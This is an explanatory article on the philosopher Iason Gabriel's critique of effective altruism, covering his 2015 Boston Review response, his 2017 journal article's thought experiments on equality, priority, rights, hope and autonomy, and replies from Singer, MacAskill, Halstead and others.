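# Iason Gabriel on effective altruism, before and after joining DeepMind

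## Gabriel's Oxford work and the 2015 Boston Review exchange

Effective altruism is a movement and a philosophy that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money or career. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, became one of its academic critics while working at Oxford, and in 2017 left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to work on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He was sympathetic to effective altruism and shared its view that people in rich countries give far too little to the very poor. He disagreed with effective altruists about what a giver ought to care about besides suffering and early death.

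Gabriel had also worked outside universities, for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. He holds an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy and has had visiting posts at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the World Bank, according to *Iason Gabriel*, a profile on the site of MINT, a research group that lists him as an affiliate. He joined DeepMind in August 2017, according to me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, and now leads its Humanity, Ethics and Alignment team.

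### Effective altruism in 2015

Effective altruism's best-known thinkers in 2015 were Peter Singer, a philosopher at Princeton, and William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford. Singer had argued since the early 1970s that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017) cites MacAskill's estimate that people in rich countries can benefit someone in extreme poverty about a hundred times more than they can benefit themselves with the same money.

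Several organisations turned this outlook into advice and grants. GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, studied aid charities and published a short list of those where it expected a donation to achieve most. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave large sums to charities GiveWell recommended. Some individuals took highly paid jobs so they could donate more, which the movement calls earning to give. Singer opened the lead essay of the 2015 forum with one of them, a former Princeton student who chose Wall Street over an academic career. His list of things effective altruists do, reproduced in HistPhil's *In The Boston Review*, includes living modestly, researching charities and giving a kidney to a stranger. The essay's central claim, in Boston Review's *The logic of effective altruism* (2015), was that even a minimally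 ethical life requires devoting a good share of what one can spare to improving the world.

The terms "welfarism" and "consequentialism" recur in the debate that followed. Welfarism is the view that outcomes are good only to the extent that they make lives go better. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. A person can accept welfarism without accepting consequentialism. For example, someone might think that only welfare makes an outcome good and still refuse to break a promise to produce more of it. Utilitarianism combines the two views and adds up everyone's welfare, counting each person's equally.

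A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people or villages at random to receive a programme or not, and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the programme and not to, say, a good harvest. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) combine years lost to early death with years lived with illness, the latter weighted by severity. If one person dies thirty years early and another lives for ten years with a condition that has a weight of 0.2, the losses are 30 and 2 DALYs. A programme that prevented both for $3,200 would cost $100 per DALY, which an evaluator could compare with the figure for a quite different programme.

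Gabriel treated welfarism, consequentialism and a taste for measurement as typical of effective altruism, though he allowed that not every member held all three. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied to him in *Effective altruism*, rejecting the picture of the movement as utilitarianism applied to global health with RCTs and DALY estimates, and describing something much broader.

### What affluent people owe

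Gabriel's view of the duty to give was close to Singer's. In *The Problem with Yuppie Ethics*, published in *Utilitas*, Gabriel (2017) attacks the view that rich people may spend large amounts on themselves even when this leaves people in extreme poverty unaided. The term "yuppie ethics" comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who in 1988 described an imagined right to gourmet dinners that overrides children's right to adequate food.

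Few philosophers would defend the view in those words. The respectable argument for it relies on what Samuel Scheffler called an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests extra weight. If C is your loss from helping and L is the loss to others if you don't help, strict impartiality requires you to help whenever L is greater than C. Scheffler's version requires you to help only when L is greater than C times a multiplier, M. The result therefore depends on M, and if M is high enough, a restaurant meal outweighs a child's life.

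Gabriel answers with the "continuity constraint", on which the strength of a permission must be continuous with the reasons for having it in morality at all. Philosophers usually defend the prerogative by saying that a wholly impartial morality would alienate people from their own lives and destroy their integrity, since they would have to treat their projects and attachments as mere inputs to a sum. Gabriel accepts this, but argues that the defence does not cover sacrifices that neither alienate people nor damage their integrity, so morality can routinely demand them.

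Gabriel's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Affluence and Poverty* (2013), works out an earlier version of the argument at length and grades costs as serious, moderate or minor. Losing a month's rent, a child's school meals or an important relationship is a serious cost. A cancelled holiday or a slower mortgage is a moderate cost, and giving up luxury spending is a minor one. Gabriel is willing to grant a prerogative that lets parents buy school meals for their own child when the money could save another child's life, though this already uses a very large M. He does not extend it to luxuries, because a morality that forbids them while people are dying does not go against anyone's nature. He concludes that affluent people must give up luxuries and probably bear moderate costs too, except when they could do more only by abandoning a central project or a loving relationship, or by losing things essential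 to functioning as an agent.

Gabriel considers two objections in the thesis. The first is that it would require affluent people to give too much, and most of them would agree. Gabriel distrusts this intuition because the affluent have a stake in it, and because the powerful do much to shape moral norms. The second comes from the philosopher Richard Miller, who holds that we need to give only up to the point where giving more would carry a significant risk of worsening our lives. Miller counts some stylish clothes, the occasional good restaurant and better than minimal stereo equipment among the things worth protecting. Gabriel replies that people in extreme poverty might not begrudge the rich their essential relationships and commitments, but could reasonably object to dying for the sake of a stereo. In his view, integrity needs room for some of the goods that give a life meaning, but not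 for all of them at once.

This works well against casual luxury but less well against someone whose whole life is devoted to wine or opera. For such cases, the *Utilitas* article relies on an "objective" notion of integrity, under which a person's self-conception counts only if they are not seriously deceived about their moral obligations. A defender of the permissive view can fairly object that those obligations were the point in dispute. The constraint also separates costs by kind and does not by itself set a value for M or a share of income to give.

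Gabriel's thesis covered the duties of governments as well as individuals. He wanted the governments of rich countries to take on eradicating poverty by giving more and better aid and ending practices that harm the poor. He thought this would leave individuals freer to pursue their own goals and would be fairer, more stable and more legitimate than private philanthropy alone. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Singer for detailed comments and MacAskill for discussion. When the forum appeared two years later, he already knew both men and preferred institutions to donors as the main remedy for poverty.

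### The case against "moral blindness"

Gabriel began his short response in Boston Review by agreeing that doing the most good one can is a plausible account of what morality requires in a world with so much extreme poverty. He then asked what "good" meant. In practice, he wrote, effective altruists draw on their utilitarian roots and take it to mean preventing as much suffering and premature death as possible, so other values, including social justice, tend to get less priority. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's remark that justice and liberty, each "as an end in itself", were not "things we're interested in".

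Gabriel acknowledged that effective altruists value justice as a means, and that they see good practical reasons to promote equality, attend to the worst off and respect human rights. But someone who values these things only for their effects has no reason to regret their loss whenever welfare is slightly higher without them. This is what Gabriel meant by "forms of moral blindness".

His first example was the people who are hardest to help. The most vulnerable members of a poor population are often illiterate, live in remote places and face discrimination, and many have disabilities that rule out some gains in welfare. A donor who looks only for the greatest total gain will therefore tend to help others instead, and if every donor reasons this way, those most in need get systematically less. The response gives no figures on how often this happens. Such a donor already favours poor countries,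 because a given sum does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Gabriel's complaint is that the donor tends to overlook the neediest people within those countries. He turned this complaint into a thought experiment in his 2017 article.

Gabriel also used sweatshops to raise the question of rights. Singer had shown some sympathy for the idea that running a factory in a poor country, and paying its workers better than the average, could count as effective altruism, and MacAskill had written that there was "no question" that sweatshops benefit people in poor countries. Gabriel argued that both treated income as what mattered, but that workers also have a right to adequate protection from dangerous conditions, and that sweatshop labour makes some people better off at the expense of those injured or killed in accidents. Singer's remark gives this charge little support, since an owner who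 pays well may also run a safe factory, but MacAskill's gives it more. A utilitarian would count the deaths too, and would oppose any factory where they outweighed the wages. The disagreement is about factories where the wages outweigh the deaths, which a utilitarian would consider a net gain even though, on Gabriel's view, some people benefit at the expense of others.

A common defence of sweatshops is that the workers choose the job. Gabriel answered that affluent nations help to force the choice between exploitation and destitution, when they could instead use trade, aid and the reform of global institutions to reduce poverty while upholding labour standards. Until those nations act, he argued, their residents gain from a global order that "foreseeably and avoidably harms the poor". People in rich countries therefore have an additional reason to support advocacy organisations that press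 governments for fairer institutions. This reason rests on their benefiting from a harm rather than on generosity, so it would apply even if a donation elsewhere did more good.

Gabriel advised effective altruists against trying to settle these questions by argument, because doing so would tie the movement to a moral theory that might be false and put off people who might otherwise join. He recommended that the movement instead be pluralist about value, working with people who want less suffering, a fair distribution of gains and respect for rights, and advising them on how to achieve those aims effectively. His example was the Gates Foundation, which had committed itself to the poorest of the poor even when they are difficult to help.

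Other respondents also raised political objections. The economist Daron Acemoglu warned that when charities take over services people expect from the state, this may weaken both trust in the state and its ability to provide anything else. The economist Angus Deaton argued that development is a political problem which aid often makes worse, citing Rwanda, where he believed health aid had helped sustain an oppressive president. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein objected that a movement of affluent givers excludes poor people from its ranks and teaches donors to see themselves as saviours. Acemoglu and Deaton mostly disputed what aid achieves, whereas Gabriel's objection would hold even if every estimate of lives saved were correct.

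### Singer's reply and the "slippery utilitarian"

In his closing reply in Boston Review, Singer grouped these four as critics who thought effective altruists would neglect large-scale political and economic reform. He answered with expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A campaign with a one per cent chance of helping a million people has an expected value of ten thousand people helped, which a donor can compare with a health programme sure to help five thousand. Singer granted that no RCT can test a national reform, but said effective altruists will estimate its chances and advocate it if its expected value is higher. Evidence that another strategy works better therefore cannot refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would adopt that strategy. He also defended treating symptoms ("Not bad for Band-Aids"), because sometimes nobody knows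 the root causes of poverty or can change them, and treating symptoms then saves lives and preserves sight.

Ben Kuhn named this manoeuvre and objected to it in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, a blog post from soon after the forum. This kind of criticism cannot refute the bare claim that one should improve the world as effectively as possible. But effective altruism is also a group of people who reach a rough consensus about what that claim implies, and they can get it wrong. The critics were saying that the group had not adopted strategies that looked promising, and saying that effective altruism favours whatever works best does not answer that criticism. Kuhn thought Singer should either have shown that the critics' strategies were not better or have conceded that the community had made a mistake.

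Kuhn was right about the logic, although Singer had gone slightly beyond it by mentioning that his book *The Most Good You Can Do* recommends some advocacy work for the poor. In a comment under the post, Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making venture of GiveWell and Good Ventures, already had programmes on criminal justice reform, immigration and macroeconomic policy, though they were only getting started. It also wanted to look into structural remedies for global poverty but did not yet have the staff. So the movement paid some attention to politics, but the critics had described its priorities on global poverty, the subject of the forum, fairly accurately.

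Expected value also leaves out part of Gabriel's argument. He had said that citizens of rich countries profit from a harmful system and therefore owe something. Singer's test compares donations by how much good they do, so it counts that obligation only if meeting it also raises welfare. Singer did not discuss the sweatshop example or the people who are hardest to reach.

He replied to the complaint about justice in one sentence, writing that there is "no party line" on such matters and that not all effective altruists will agree with Karnofsky in allowing justice only instrumental value. That is surely true of individuals, but Gabriel had alleged only a tendency. In a passage that Gabriel quotes in the 2017 article, Singer himself says effective altruists tend to see justice, freedom and equality "not as good in themselves" but as good for their effects on social welfare. And if the movement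 really has no party line, it has little reason to refuse Gabriel's request for advice for donors who value justice for its own sake.

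## The 2017 article: values that effective altruism leaves out

Gabriel expanded his 2015 complaint into "Effective Altruism and Its Critics", published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2017. The article began as a working paper titled "What's Wrong with Effective Altruism?" People inside the movement commented on it, including MacAskill, Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, and Toby Ord, who founded the donors' organisation Giving What We Can. Gabriel concludes that the movement deserves support and that effective altruists can answer most of the objections he discusses, though sometimes only by changing how they work.

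Gabriel thought effective altruism could do a great deal of good by persuading donors to give even slightly more effectively, provided that its advice was sound. Private giving in the United States exceeded $200 billion a year, more than all the world's development aid, and very little of it reached the poorest people.

### Thin and thick effective altruism

Gabriel defines thin effective altruism as the claim that we should do the most good we can, using a substantial part of our spare resources. It leaves open what counts as good. It assumes that careful analysis of evidence can produce sound general advice, but a utilitarian and a strict egalitarian could both accept that. Thick effective altruism adds welfarism, a strong form of consequentialism and a reliance on measurement. Under this version, we should maximise the sum of individual welfare "at all times", preferably using cost-effectiveness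 analysis and randomised trials to work out how.

Gabriel criticises the thick version because he thinks its assumptions explain many of the movement's judgements and much of what sets it apart. The distinction also helps address Kuhn's earlier complaint that Singer retreats from what the community recommends to the bare claim that one should do whatever works best. That claim is close to thin effective altruism, which Gabriel does not attack.

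Surveys suggest that the consequentialist part of the description fitted most members. The working paper cited one in which 69 per cent were consequentialists, 5 per cent were virtue ethicists, who start from good character, and 2 per cent were deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, reports a 2017 survey of 1,843 members in which 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism, 12.6 per cent towards another form of consequentialism, 5.2 per cent towards virtue ethics and 3.9 per cent towards deontology. The remaining 25.5 per cent had no opinion or did not know the terms. Of those who picked a theory, about 88 per cent picked a consequentialist one. The sample was self-selected, and MacAskill learned that one respondent took utilitarianism to mean any theory that a utility function can represent.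 Even so, the figures would have to be badly wrong for Gabriel's description to be a caricature.

### Equality, priority and rights

Gabriel tests the thick version on hypothetical choices for a donor. In *Two villages*, two villages in different countries need help, and neither knows of the other. The donor can split the money equally, which does substantial good, or give it all to one village, which does very slightly more. Effective altruists usually have practical reasons to dislike inequality: it breeds resentment, lets some people dominate others and erodes public goods. None of these applies to villages that never interact, so the thick version gives the donor no reason to prefer the equal split. Many people would say there is a reason, because it is unfair for one village to get everything and the other nothing when neither did anything to deserve it.

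An early reader of the working paper objected that real donors give alongside many others. If the others top up whichever village has less, your choice changes nothing. If they have split $1 million evenly and the right division is 60 to 40, all of your $1,000 should go to the village that is short of its share, whatever you think of equality. This is sensible advice for small donors, but it assumes that somebody has already worked out why 60 to 40 is right, which requires a view about equality. A foundation that controls the whole budget still faces the choice Gabriel describes.

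In *Ultra-poverty*, one programme works with literate men in towns and lifts many of them out of poverty. The alternative works mainly with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who start out worse off, and raises total welfare by less. In an example with invented numbers, the urban programme gives 100 people 10 units of welfare each, for a total of 1,000, and the rural programme gives 60 people 12 units each, for a total of 720. A thick effective altruist therefore funds the urban programme.

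Under the priority principle, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so each rural unit is multiplied by a weight. The rural programme wins if the weight is above about 1.39, because its 720 units then count for more than 1,000. The weight expresses a further moral claim, since the units measure welfare and so already reflect the fact that a dollar does more for a poorer person.

The result then depends on how large the weight should be, and Gabriel does not propose a figure. He points out that helping the very poorest costs more, because a programme has to deal with remoteness, illness and discrimination together. If the rural programme cost twice as much per person, the same budget would reach 30 people, its total would fall to 360, and the weight would have to exceed about 2.78. Many people who accept the principle would hesitate at a weight that large. Gabriel also leaves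 out animals for reasons of space. This omission matters here because animals may be among the worst off and cost relatively little to help.

Gabriel offers two grounds for the principle. Meeting the most urgent claims first may be a basic part of morality, or it may follow from the need to justify a state's institutions to the people who do worst under them. The second ground is hard to extend to private donors abroad because, unlike a state, they do not coerce anyone.

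*Sweatshop* concerns a country where dangerous factory work has lifted many people out of poverty and killed some of them. A group of NGOs asks the donor to fund a campaign for safety laws. The campaign would probably succeed but would also reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believes most effective altruists would refuse even if they had no other way to do good with the money. In his view, they overlook rights, which are justified claims that we cannot simply add up and trade against other people's gains.

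This case needs more than Gabriel's complaint that sweatshops help some workers at the expense of others. A donor who declines to fund the campaign does not injure anyone, so a rule against injuring people for the greater good does not require the donor to fund it. The donor needs a reason to protect other people's rights as well as to respect them. Gabriel mentions one such reason in a note. The economist Amartya Sen treats the fulfilment of rights as part of what makes an outcome good, and so as a goal to promote. But a donor who adopts Sen's view also has to decide how many job losses a safer factory would justify.

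### Hope and autonomy

In his discussion of method, Gabriel uses the remaining two thought experiments to argue that effective altruists' measurements leave out things that matter. In *Medicine*, a donor chooses between two national plans against HIV/AIDS. One spends everything on condoms, and the other spends 90 per cent on condoms and 10 per cent on antiretroviral drugs for people already infected. Gabriel assumes that condoms avert far more harm per dollar, so effective altruists will tend to choose the plan without drugs. Yet most governments and affected populations have rejected strategies that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel attributes this to the value of hope. People may prefer to live where they can expect treatment if they fall ill, even if fewer people are helped overall, and hope also keeps people in hardship from giving up.

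In a discussion of their 2017 reply to Gabriel, Halstead and colleagues pointed out that a consequentialist can accept all of this. If hope is part of welfare and DALYs leave it out, then DALYs are the wrong measure of welfare and should be replaced or supplemented. That seems right, and Gabriel says hope contributes to well-being. The size of the effect matters too. Suppose the full budget would prevent 1,000 infections, another invented figure. Moving a tenth of it to drugs would mean preventing roughly 100 fewer, and the patients' gains plus everyone's hope would have to outweigh that. According to a footnote, the priority principle also gives people who already have HIV a claim to some treatment, because having HIV is worse than being at risk of it. Better measurement of welfare would not account for that argument.

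In *Participation*, villagers need a water and sanitation system to get rid of parasites. National contractors could build it, or a project could help the villagers design and build their own, which would work less well. A cost-effectiveness analysis done when the system is completed favours the contractors. Gabriel replies that people value choosing their community's path and acting on that choice themselves, for reasons of autonomy and self-esteem. He adds that villagers may look after a system they built, so it may last longer, and that they learn skills they can use again.

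Durability and skills are ordinary benefits that an evaluator could measure by returning after ten years. Self-esteem is plausibly part of welfare. A welfarist would have reason to object only to autonomy, and only if it is supposed to matter apart from any effect on how well people's lives go. *Medicine* and *Participation* are therefore mostly arguments for better measurement, whereas the objections in the earlier cases would still apply if measurement were perfect.

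### Whether Gabriel holds the objections

It is not entirely clear from the article which objections are Gabriel's own. He often attributes them to "critics" or to people with a certain intuition, and says his task is to weigh them. One reader of the reply by Halstead and colleagues thought Gabriel was collecting and clarifying other people's criticisms so that the movement could act on them. Halstead and colleagues answered that they were fairly sure he endorsed the objections about systemic change and donors' impact, and less sure about the rest.

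Gabriel's 2015 contribution to the Boston Review forum, *Response to Effective Altruism*, shows that he held some of these objections himself. It ran under the line that focusing on the greatest gain "may lead to systematic neglect", and in it he argued that the movement tends to pass over the neediest people and that income does not excuse dangerous factories. These are the objections behind *Ultra-poverty* and *Sweatshop*. He also wanted room for donors who care about a fair distribution, which is weaker than saying that equality matters in itself. There is less evidence that he shared the objections about hope and autonomy, although the 2017 article recommends changes in response to both and rejects neither.

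### Tie-breaking, a rights audit and disjunctive advice

Effective altruists could deny that equality, priority and rights have independent weight, or say that these values apply to states but not to private donors. Gabriel rejects both answers for two reasons he gave in 2015, that consequentialism might be false and that such answers would put off potential supporters. The worry about consequentialism is a weaker objection to the second answer, since someone can think that justice is mainly a matter for states without being a consequentialist. He recommends a more accommodating response.

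His most modest proposal is to use equality and priority as tie-breakers. When the difference between two programmes' estimated impacts is within the margin of error, an evaluator could prefer the one that spreads benefits more evenly or helps worse-off people. Gabriel concedes in footnote 22 that this would not change the verdict in *Two villages* or *Ultra-poverty*, because in both cases he stipulates that one option produces more welfare. In practice, tie-breaking might achieve more than he implies. Nobody working from field data could be confident of a gain as small as the one in *Two villages*, and if the estimates were rough enough, evaluators might not be able to distinguish 1,000 from 720 either.

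Gabriel also suggests a rights audit. Evaluators would check whether the programmes they recommend seriously harm anyone, and examine those that do more closely. This would identify a development project that raised average incomes by evicting a few families. It would not help in *Sweatshop*, because the complaint there is that the donor refuses to fund a campaign, which leaves no recommended programme to audit.

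The main remaining option is disjunctive advice, which means separate recommendations for people with different values. Consequentialists would keep the existing lists. For donors who care about equality or priority, evaluators would add weights for who benefits, so the *Ultra-poverty* figures might be 1,000 against 720 for one donor and 1,000 against 1,080 for another. Donors who give rights special weight would get a list of programmes free of objectionable trade-offs. A charity that did well on every list would be a robust choice under moral disagreement. Beckstead suggested malaria nets to Gabriel as an example, since they help some of the world's poorest people, save children who would otherwise die in infancy, and do not infringe anyone's rights.

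Gabriel rests the case for this pluralism, in footnote 24, on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that "a plurality of reasonable yet incompatible comprehensive doctrines" is the normal result of free institutions. On this basis, he argues that the movement should avoid committing itself to moral claims that are hard to justify in public life. But Rawls was writing about constitutional states, whose laws coerce people who disagree with them. Charity evaluators have no such power, and voluntary groups such as churches often commit themselves to contested doctrines.

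The practical case for pluralism is stronger. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, observes that effective altruists must consider the movement's growth when deciding which commitments are essential. A donor who thinks equality matters is more likely to use advice that takes equality into account.

Disjunctive advice also needs limits, and Gabriel says only that donors would choose their values "within certain parameters". MacAskill points out that if any view of the good were allowed, a white supremacist could count as an effective altruist. He considers admitting only "reasonable" views, the natural choice for a follower of Rawls, but rejects this because it is hard to say which views are reasonable and because it would misdescribe a community so focused on wellbeing.

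### How effective altruists replied

Halstead and five colleagues, including staff of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, published a reply in 2017 and thanked Gabriel for his comments. They mainly argued that the idea of effective altruism is separate from what the community does, so criticism of the community's habits need not count against the idea. *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim's later paper on the dispute, reports that they defined effective altruists as people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can benefit other people most, and then act on what they find. They also listed organisations working on animal suffering, human extinction and career choice to show that the movement was wider than global health.

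Gabriel had already accepted that thin effective altruism is compatible with many moral theories, so this part of the reply mostly restates his distinction. The reply's definition is also slightly thicker than his, because it refers to benefiting others and his referred only to doing good.

The reply is stronger on actual charities. Halstead and colleagues said Gabriel had failed to show that effective altruists' recommendations depend on utilitarianism, and thought it "reasonable to believe" that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, does very well on egalitarian and prioritarian criteria. A child who dies of malaria at two has had far less of a life than almost any poor adult, so someone who gives priority to those with the worst lives overall has good reason to buy nets. Some early readers of the working paper likewise complained that Gabriel had not identified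 a real recommendation that neglected justice. He did cite research suggesting that microfinance donors face the choice in *Ultra-poverty*, but that does not show that GiveWell chooses wrongly.

Lim notes that a moral theory can value saving these children and still rank something else higher. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare nets with a programme aimed at the very poorest, using explicit weights. A reader of the reply complained that nobody had ranked charities by the values of non-utilitarians. The reply's authors answered that they had made only a modest claim, which their evidence supported. That is fair, but it leaves donors who care about equality without the ranking Gabriel had asked for.

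MacAskill's own definition comes closer to Gabriel's position. He defines effective altruism as the project of working out how to do the most good with given resources and then using the findings, with the good "tentatively" understood in terms of everyone's wellbeing, counted impartially. The definition includes no obligation to take part. MacAskill also says effective altruists may use only means that respect side-constraints, which are limits on what one may do even for a better outcome. These constraints rule out violating people's rights in order to raise welfare, but they do not give the donor in *Sweatshop* a reason to fund the campaign.

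He defines the assumption about wellbeing precisely. Two outcomes with the same people and the same distribution of wellbeing are equally good, even if different people occupy each level. Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept this because they care about the pattern of wellbeing, so the definition is compatible with the values in *Two villages* and *Ultra-poverty*. But it excludes autonomy as a good in itself, because if the villagers in *Participation* end up with the same wellbeing whoever builds the system, the two projects count as equally good. It also conflicts with the belief that inequality is bad only when people are not responsible for it, since swapping the positions of a reckless person and an unlucky one leaves the pattern unchanged.

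MacAskill calls all this a working assumption, which the movement would drop if it came to believe that the best ways of doing good involved something besides wellbeing. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 per cent wanted welfarism and impartiality in the definition and 25 per cent did not. He also thinks effective altruists are unlikely to work on correcting an injustice when they could do more good by leaving it in place. Gabriel had described the movement's priorities in much the same way.

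Openness to other values also limits how effective altruists can criticize other people's giving. Singer and MacAskill both contrast the cost of training a guide dog, around $40,000 to $50,000, with the far smaller cost of preventing blindness in a poor country, which Singer puts at $20 to $100 a case. Lim replies that someone who pays for guide dogs may want a society that includes disabled people, and preventing blindness abroad does not serve that aim. Effective altruists can still tell this donor about a guide-dog charity that does the same work for less, or argue that wellbeing matters more than inclusion, but they cannot present the comparison as neutral. An evaluator who adopted disjunctive advice would face the same limit. That may be one reason to resist the proposal, since part of effective altruism's appeal was that effective altruists were willing to say some causes do much more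 good than others.

Some later work resembles what Gabriel proposed. *Effective Justice* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2020) is about the cost-effectiveness of activities meant to reduce injustice, a subject that had received little attention. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by a research team at Rethink Priorities, concludes that donors should support the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) under contractualism, the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect.

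## Evidence, donors' impact and systemic change, 2015 to 2019

In the rest of his 2017 article, Gabriel asks whether effective altruists achieve as much as they think they do. These objections do not depend on valuing equality or rights, so a donor who cares only about welfare has just as much reason to worry about them.

### What randomised trials leave out

Gabriel explained that effective altruists choose a cause by asking how large the problem is, whether it has a proven remedy, and whether other donors neglect it. Evaluators then audit the charities working on it. He thought it made sense to start with public health, where good data make it easier to tell very good programmes from very bad ones, but he feared that evaluators would get used to a standard of proof that other fields cannot meet.

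A randomised controlled trial needs many similar units, such as villages. A country has only one trade policy and one labour code, so a campaign to change either has no control group. Trials are also expensive and poorly suited to projects that take a long time to work. At the time, all but one of the top charities on GiveWell's and Giving What We Can's lists treated neglected tropical diseases, a field in which many trials had been done.

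One would expect that pattern from a bias towards trials, but also if cheap health programmes really were the most cost-effective. To find out which explanation was right, someone would have to assess campaigns by other methods. The Open Philanthropy Project had begun to do this with natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to produce something like a treatment group and a control group, and concluded that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective. GiveWell had also moved away from DALYs and said it preferred conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

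Gabriel welcomed all this but thought that top-charity status still depended too much on the older kind of evidence. He wanted evaluators to give charities money and technical help to demonstrate their results over several years. He also wanted evaluators to publish standards for judging advocacy. Until they had them, he thought, they should be more open about the limits of their rankings, because a campaigning organisation could lose its reputation without anyone having properly assessed its work.

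Halstead and colleagues replied that effective altruism is broader than RCTs and DALYs. This is plainly right about the movement as a whole, since nobody can run a trial on human extinction, but it is less convincing about the advice on global poverty. One reader thought the reply had missed a stronger version of the objection. The reader argued that even if evaluators are willing to consider a campaign, its expected value will be so uncertain that they will usually prefer a charity with solid evidence, and concluded that effective altruists would have stayed out of the movement against slavery. Others answered that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time in opposing slavery, and that many effective altruists work on factory farming and artificial intelligence, where results are also hard to quantify. These examples count against a general bias, but they don't explain why the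 movement is more cautious about poverty.

### Whose money a donation replaces

Effective altruists often recommend earning to give because, if you turn down a job at a charity, someone with similar skills will probably take it, whereas the person who takes a banking job in your place is unlikely to give away much of the salary. Gabriel applied the same reasoning to donations. Top charities can use only so much money before their results get worse, and large foundations such as Good Ventures support the same charities as small donors. If a foundation would have filled the gap, the charity does the same work with or without the small donor's gift, which mainly leaves the foundation with more to spend.

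As a hypothetical example, suppose a gift would save one life, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a foundation would have given the money instead. Suppose also that the foundation's next-best use of the money does half as much good. The gift then has a 10 per cent chance of adding one life saved and a 90 per cent chance of freeing money that does half as much good elsewhere. Its expected counterfactual impact is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55 of a life. More generally, if p is the chance of replacement and v is the value of the foundation's next-best use relative to the charity, the gift is worth 1 − p(1 − v) of a life.

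An early reader of the working paper accepted this reasoning but thought it could mean that donations do more good. A donor who replaces a foundation's money has the impact of whatever the foundation funds next, and this reader expected some of the Open Philanthropy Project's grants to do substantially more good than malaria nets. If the next use is 20 per cent better, the same gift is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.18 lives.

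However, p and v are unlikely to both be high. A foundation that funds its best options first would fund anything better than nets before filling the gap for nets. For v to exceed 1, the foundation would need another reason to fill the gap, such as keeping a good charity alive, or a better opportunity would have to turn up later. GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld said in 2015 that GiveWell had not yet found large-scale opportunities better than its top charities. On that evidence, v was probably no higher than 1.

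Gabriel also asked why large donors had not already given the top charities all the money they could use. They might have other good options that individuals lack, such as founding new organisations. They might not want a charity to depend on one funder, because it could become less accountable and would be in trouble if the funder's priorities changed. Or they might want to leave some outstanding charities for ordinary donors, so that the movement could keep recruiting. Gabriel thought at least one large donor would very probably still step in if small donations fell.

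The worry about dependence supports the opposite conclusion, though. If a foundation will pay no more than half of a charity's budget and has reached that limit, it will give less when other people give less, so a small gift brings in foundation money instead of replacing it. The Open Philanthropy Project once had a policy of splitting the funding of GiveWell's top charities with other donors.

Both p and v change with the amount of money available. In December 2014, GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor people, could use another $25–30 million over the coming year. The following March, Good Ventures gave it $25 million, which covered most of the gap. Gabriel's estimate of how readily large donors would step in dates from that period, as does the $3,340 he cites as the cost of saving a life, so neither is a safe guide for a donor in 2026.

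Even a gift with little direct effect might help to change how people think about giving, and Gabriel believed this change could eventually achieve more than any foundation. But nobody can test this prediction with the rigour that effective altruists expect of charities, and he remarked that effective altruists too "appear to be acting on faith to some extent".

### Trade rules and the language of charity

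Many of the changes that would most help the poorest people are institutional. Gabriel cites estimates that trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year and that illicit financial flows cost them another $25 billion. These estimates come from works published in 2010 and 2011, so they indicate the rough scale of losses then rather than today.

When losses from protectionism are this large, even a campaign that will probably fail can be worth funding. If a $10 million campaign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending a tenth of those losses, the expected gain would be $10 million for every year the reform lasted, or $100 million over ten years. Singer had used the same kind of calculation to defend the movement in 2015. But a campaigner's estimate of the chance of success could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The money a poor country gains from trade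 may also not reach its poorest people.

Some critics go further and say that effective altruists make reform less likely. They argue that talk of charity places the giver above the receiver and hides how affluent people benefit from arrangements that harm the poor. They also argue that "doing good" sounds optional, so people may not see it as a duty that they should press their governments to meet. Gabriel cites psychological research suggesting that a focus on giving money makes people more individualistic, but he offers no direct evidence that people who take up effective altruism become less politically active. He regards the problem as one of wording, since most effective altruists believe that promoting good outcomes is a duty, and he advises them to work with social psychologists on how they present it.

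### Cause-neutrality and constancy of purpose

Effective altruists aim to be cause-neutral, meaning they are ready to switch to whichever problem currently offers the most good per unit of effort. Gabriel found this attractive but noted that abolitionists and civil rights campaigners had worked very differently, starting as small groups committed to a particular moral end. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink call such groups "norm entrepreneurs" because they change what the public considers acceptable, and politicians then respond.

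Gabriel lists four ways these movements benefited from constancy of purpose. They built up specialist knowledge and improved their message over time. They attracted people who admired their integrity. They kept going when their chances looked poor. Because they campaigned continuously, they noticed political openings that occasional campaigners would have missed. A cause-neutral movement risks losing all of this, and outsiders may find it "skittish". For people who want fair global institutions, Gabriel suggests starting from that goal and "reasoning backwards" to what would bring it about.

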